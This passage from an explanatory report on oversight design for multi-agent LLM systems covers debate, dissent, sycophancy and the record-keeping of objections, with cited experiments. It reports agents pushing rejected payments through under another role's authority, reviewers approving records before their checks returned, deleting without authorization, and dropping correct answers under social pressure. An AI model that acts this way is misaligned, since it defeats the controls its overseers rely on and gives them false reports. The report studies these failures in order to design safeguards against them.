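| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic subjects | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

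Self-correction did better in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because every agent had to read what the others wrote.

Debating teams often rejected correct answers. At least one Ministral agent had the right answer to 53.0% of the mathematics questions, but the team chose it only 20.7% of the time. Agents that were right abandoned their answers in 70% of cases after reading the others. Qwen scored higher in mathematics (63.2%) when it read reasoning about unrelated problems than when it read its peers' reasoning about the same problem.

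Stronger models may gain more from debate. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) tested groups of three copies of a model, including models that reason at length before answering. In all eleven comparisons with reasoning switched on, agents that debated ended with more correct answers than agents that revised alone, though the difference was clear in only seven.

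Much of this gap seems to come from ties. In twelve comparisons, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate when a group without a majority counted as wrong. When Li and colleagues instead gave a tied group the score expected from picking one of its answers at random, revising alone ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. A directing agent doesn't need its reviewers to produce a majority, and would probably benefit from knowing that they disagree.

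Ignoring the discussion would also be a mistake. Li and colleagues worked out what would have happened in 6,525 debates if each group had kept its first majority answer. This would have prevented 251 cases in which a correct majority became wrong, but lost 804 in which a wrong majority became correct.

A developer can keep both benefits by having each reviewer record its findings alone before the reviewers talk to each other. The directing agent would receive these first findings along with the later ones. Disagreement in the first round is a useful warning, because among debates that began with a correct majority, those that later went wrong usually started with more disagreement than those that didn't. Reviewers should also be able to see their own first findings during the discussion, since Gemma, in the latitude experiment, changed its answer far more often when it couldn't see its first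 one.

### Whether reviewers should run different models

Copies of one model may all miss the same problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that one reviewer catches 60% of serious problems. Three reviewers who miss problems independently will together catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But if the model cannot recognize 30% of the problems at all, three copies of it will together catch at most 70%.

The measured gains from mixing models are much smaller than this. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) found in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* that three copies of Qwen3-32B scored 72.1% on a difficult general-knowledge test after debating. Replacing one copy with Llama 3.3 70B raised the score to 73.0%. In two-agent debates, the mixed pair did slightly worse than two copies of Qwen (65.8% against 66.6%). These scores measure how often a group settled on the right answer, not how many separate problems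 a mixed set of reviewers would find, which matters more in the billing project.

A second model also has to be good at reviewing. Ma and colleagues had four models audit the same 100 records of agents at work, 44 of which contained a known failure. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged all 44 and Kimi K2.6 flagged 41, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18. Grok often marked a record clean before its inspection commands had returned anything. A developer who added Grok for variety would have added a reviewer that approved most of the records containing failures.

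### Asking for dissent

Developers can also tell agents to speak up. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, asks Claude in general terms to raise disagreements with the agents it works with and not to go along with a group drifting towards something harmful. It also says that a system of several agents is only as trustworthy as its members' willingness to check one another.

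Such a document shows what Anthropic is aiming for, but it isn't evidence of how Claude behaves under pressure from a superior. The outage experiment included no Claude models. A general willingness to object might not have helped much in that experiment anyway, because most of the reviewers that went along with the vice-president hadn't checked the evidence.

*Assigned dissent* is an objection that a person or agent makes because someone told them to. The best-known version is the devil's advocate, a group member who argues against whatever the others favor. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this with real disagreement in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each favored a low award and learned that two others agreed. A third person either also agreed or argued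 for a high award, and some participants knew that the experimenter had asked this person to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the arguments, so they were the same whether or not participants knew about the request.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that a devil's advocate seems to have mostly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. Their own study measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. Genuine dissenters did better than all three versions of the devil's advocate it tested, including one whose real opinion matched the assigned argument.

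Nemeth's explanation is that a person can't really argue with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist). It is unclear whether this applies to a directing agent, which can tell that an objection was assigned only if its context shows this. If the label "devil's advocate" makes a model take an argument less seriously, as it apparently does with people, then removing the label would help. Nobody seems to have tested this on models by changing only the label on an argument.

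People also tend to argue weakly for positions they don't hold, which may be less of a problem for a language model. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which, under the right conditions, an AI devil's advocate could improve people's group decisions about risk.

Even a poor objection may be useful if it breaks up a unanimous group. Nemeth points out that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that one challenger frees others to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. A lone dissenter also protected the small model that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested, though that dissenter was right.

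Assigned dissent also takes time. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, while others used dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a rival built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

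### Contrary agents and labels for agreeable ones

Yao and colleagues tested instructing agents to disagree with each other. They wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from one for a "troublemaker", which reasons for itself and readily disagrees, to one for a "peacemaker", which puts agreement first even if that makes it less accurate. They tried every combination in two-agent debates on common-sense questions.

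| Set-up in Yao and colleagues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single agent | 85.50% |
| Two Qwen agents, no special instructions | 83.62% |
| Two Qwen agents, worst combination (both peacemakers) | 81.98% |
| Two Qwen agents, best combination | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama, no special instructions | 81.00% |
| Qwen and Llama, worst combination | 78.95% |
| Qwen and Llama, best combination (both troublemakers) | 82.06% |
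| Two Qwen agents with a separate judge | 86.65% |

Pairing two very agreeable agents is a bad idea, but adding a contrary one helped little. For the two Qwen agents, the best of 45 combinations beat the ordinary set-up by only a quarter of a point, and a single agent still did better. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and contrary agents, although their pair of different models did best when both were contrary.

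A separate judge that read the debate and chose an answer helped more, adding about three points for the two Qwen agents. Whether the judge was told to be agreeable or contrary made little difference. A directing agent is in much the same position as the judge, so seeing both sides of a disagreement may matter more than having an independent temperament.

Another approach is to warn agents about peers that agree too easily. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In each discussion, a user gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the models had to say whether the user was correct. The researchers ranked the models from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on earlier measurements of how often each one sided with a user against its own answer.

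Showing the models this ranking made the final majority 10.5 percentage points more accurate than in discussions without one. It also changed which peers the models followed. When the smallest Llama model switched to a peer's view in ordinary discussions, it was following the next-largest Llama 21% of the time. With the ranking, that fell to 10%. The method takes little compute, and developers can calculate the ranking without knowing which model was right. The method also worked on 15 subjects that the researchers hadn't used to build it.

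But the user was wrong every time, so a model could improve its score just by disagreeing more often, and the experiment can't show whether the warning would make models reject a user who was right. The ranking did better than random labels, which suggests that the models were responding to its content and not only to a mention of sycophancy. The directing agent might find a ranking like this most useful for choosing reviewers, because the agent could avoid the most agreeable models.

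Developers can also adjust agents' instructions during a discussion. In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) report that adjusting them in response to the agents' interactions improved accuracy on six reasoning tests. They also found that sycophantic agents needed extra rounds to reach agreement, so reducing sycophancy may offset some of the cost of adjusting the instructions.

### Keeping an objection in the record

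An objection can reach one agent and still disappear before the decision. In 123 of 240 runs (51.3%) of the contract simulation by Ma and colleagues, the summary for the final approver kept the risk warning but dropped the name and qualifications of the reviewer who gave it. The reviewer's identity reached the approver in only nine runs. An approver who reads "no major concerns" needs to know whether that came from the lawyer who could read the company's rules or from the generalist who couldn't.

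A record of objections should contain each objector's identity and exact words, the evidence they had seen, and whether anyone has dealt with the objection. Software should keep this record outside the directing agent's context and add the open objections back, word for word, after every compaction. Some evidence suggests this would help. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, repeating a lost instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions by more than half.

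Human groups sometimes have a good reason to hide who raised an objection. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes confidential comments from junior employees and presents them as its own opinion. This protects the juniors, but listeners can no longer judge how much the critic knows. Subagents rarely need such protection. If a developer worries that the directing agent will dismiss low-ranking critics, the software can record the critics' titles without showing them to that agent.

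An agent can ask the right person and still make a mistake if nobody updates the record with the answer. In the discount simulation, one version required agents to ask the pricing committee's approver whether the discount had been approved. They did so in 29 of 30 runs, but seven runs still ended with a wrong email to the customer, compared with nine in the ordinary version. Older records that contradicted the approver's answer often remained alongside it.

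Ma and colleagues later strengthened the last check before the email went out in this simulation. Three of 20 emails were still wrong, either because an old summary had overwritten a newer approval or because an earlier record had listed the discount as further along than it was. They concluded that the company needs a single official entry for each decision, with a history of changes, and that every other record should have to match it. They haven't yet tested this design.

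The record must also affect what happens next. In the repaired contract simulation, nobody can sign until a legal review has covered every important topic in the current contract, and a log entry showing that someone started a review isn't enough. In 20 new runs, the agents signed nothing and sent every contract to a more senior reviewer. However, every contract in the test had a serious fault, so a system that blocked everything would have scored the same.

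Agents can also get around a refusal. In a simulation about customer refunds and credits, the repaired system kept payments within the company's limit, but agents sometimes got a rejected payment through by resubmitting it under a different role's authority. A directing agent could accidentally do the same by sending work to a new reviewer whenever the last one objected. To prevent this, the software should attach each objection to the work it concerns, so that the objection stays open whoever reviews the work next.

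### Why objections should carry evidence

All of these measures bring the directing agent more criticism, and models often give in to unsupported criticism. Gemma, for example, overreacted to opposing advice. Training models to stand firm can also make them ignore good evidence.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of response in four small open-weight models. When a model had answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it had answered wrongly, it received a reference note with relevant evidence. In a third version, the user presented the contents of the note as their own opinion. The table gives averages across four sets of questions.

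| Model in Ma, Zou and colleagues | Dropped a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same note as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up a correct answer when pressed without evidence more often than they corrected a wrong one after seeing evidence. All four models also gave the same information less weight when it looked like someone's opinion. A subagent that writes "I think refunds may be a problem" could therefore have less effect than one that attaches the list of tests.

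The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model accepted good evidence by about 50 points. Training it to accept evidence increased how often it did so on mathematics questions by 15 points, but also increased how often it gave in to empty pressure by nearly 12 points.

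This tradeoff didn't appear on questions about obscure facts, where the first kind of training made the same model both firmer under pressure and more open to evidence. Training for both goals at once reduced the tradeoff, but each of the four models still failed to improve at both on at least one of the four question sets. The researchers found that the two behaviors depend on many of the same components inside the models, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other. These models are small, and larger ones may separate the two behaviors more easily.

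Developers who can't change the model can still change the form objections take. If an objection comes with a command that makes the software fail, the directing agent can run the command instead of deciding how much to trust the critic.

Requiring evidence also makes criticism easier to check. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol audit agents' records using a report format that required it to identify and quote the exact step behind every finding. In 80 of 81 findings, the cited step existed and the quote matched it. When the same model wrote free text, only 42 of 87 findings passed that test. A finding with a valid citation can still be wrong, but the reader knows which step to check.

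A quota of objections would work against this. *When Roles Fail* (2026) assigned models to criticize or defend political statements. The critics kept to their role 78% of the time even when the facts supported the statement. If a code reviewer similarly objected to 78% of sound changes and to every faulty one, its objections would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.78, or about 1.3, and the directing agent would learn very little from them.

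Suppose two of the forty subagents in the billing project know of a real problem, and 5% of the others would raise a mistaken one. If objections are voluntary and both subagents who know of the real problem speak up, the directing agent receives about four objections, half of them valid. If every subagent must object to something, the directing agent receives forty, two of them valid. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take nearly seven hours instead of forty minutes. An agent that didn't check would have to ignore nearly all of them or risk abandoning a lot of sound work.

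### The billing project, redesigned

The company could rebuild the directing agent's inputs through the steps below. Evidence supports some of them, but nobody has tested the whole arrangement.

1. The directing agent gives each subagent its task and the requirements, and leaves out its own opinion of how the project is going. Otherwise, subagents may report what it seems to expect.

2. The report form asks each subagent what it didn't test, what it had to decide because the instructions didn't cover it, and which files or commands support its result. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer, so there is no quota, but a blank is not. The refund subagent now has somewhere to report the missing test, and the currency subagent has to mention that it chose its own rounding method.

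3. The software copies every concern into a record before the directing agent reads the report. The directing agent can add comments but can't edit or delete what the subagent wrote.

4. Two reviewers running different models each get the requirements and a working copy of the new software. They don't see the subagents' reports, the directing agent's plan or each other's notes. They try the things customers do, such as paying an invoice, changing an address and asking for a refund, and save their findings before they confer.

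5. A separate checker tests each concern without knowing who raised it or what the directing agent thinks. It marks the concern as confirmed, refuted or still open, and attaches the result. If it can't settle a question, it sends it to someone who can.

6. Before the decision, the software puts every confirmed or open concern back into the directing agent's context, with the original wording and the evidence. It also groups favorable reports that rely on the same tests, so that forty reports from one test suite don't look like forty separate confirmations.

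7. The command that moves customers to the new software won't run while a serious concern is open or a confirmed problem remains. The directing agent can't close a concern by itself. If the company wants to accept a known risk, the manager has to approve that specific risk, since routine hourly approvals say very little about whether the software is ready.

By evening, the record might contain these two entries:

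| | Refunds | Currency rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent's words | "No test covers refunds. I did not try one." | "The instructions don't say how to round. I rounded each line of the invoice." |
| What it had seen | The full list of tests | The invoice code and its tests |
| Evidence | No test calls the refund function | Rounding the total instead changes some invoices by a cent |
| Check | Issue a refund on a copy of the system | Ask the finance department which method its contracts require |
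| Status | Confirmed: the refund fails | Open: waiting for finance |

The hundreds of cheerful messages in the directing agent's context may still make it too optimistic. But it can't move the customers until someone fixes the refund function and finance answers the question about rounding.

The extra computing would be modest. Two reviewers and a checker add three agents to a project that already has forty, although they may have to work longer than a typical subagent. Delay is likely to be a bigger drawback. Finance might take two days to reply, and the answer might be that a one-cent difference doesn't matter. The company could reduce such delays by deciding in advance which concerns are serious enough to stop the move.

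The company should also test the arrangement before relying on it. Developers could plant 20 known faults in trial copies of the project and count how many reach the directing agent. If 15 do, the system misses about 25% of such faults. If it also never raised false alarms, silence about a particular fault would be 4 to 1 evidence that the fault isn't there. With only 20 faults, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 2 to 1 and 9 to 1, and it would be lower for real faults that are harder to spot than the planted ones. The developers should also run some trials with no planted faults, because a system that stopped every launch would catch all 20.
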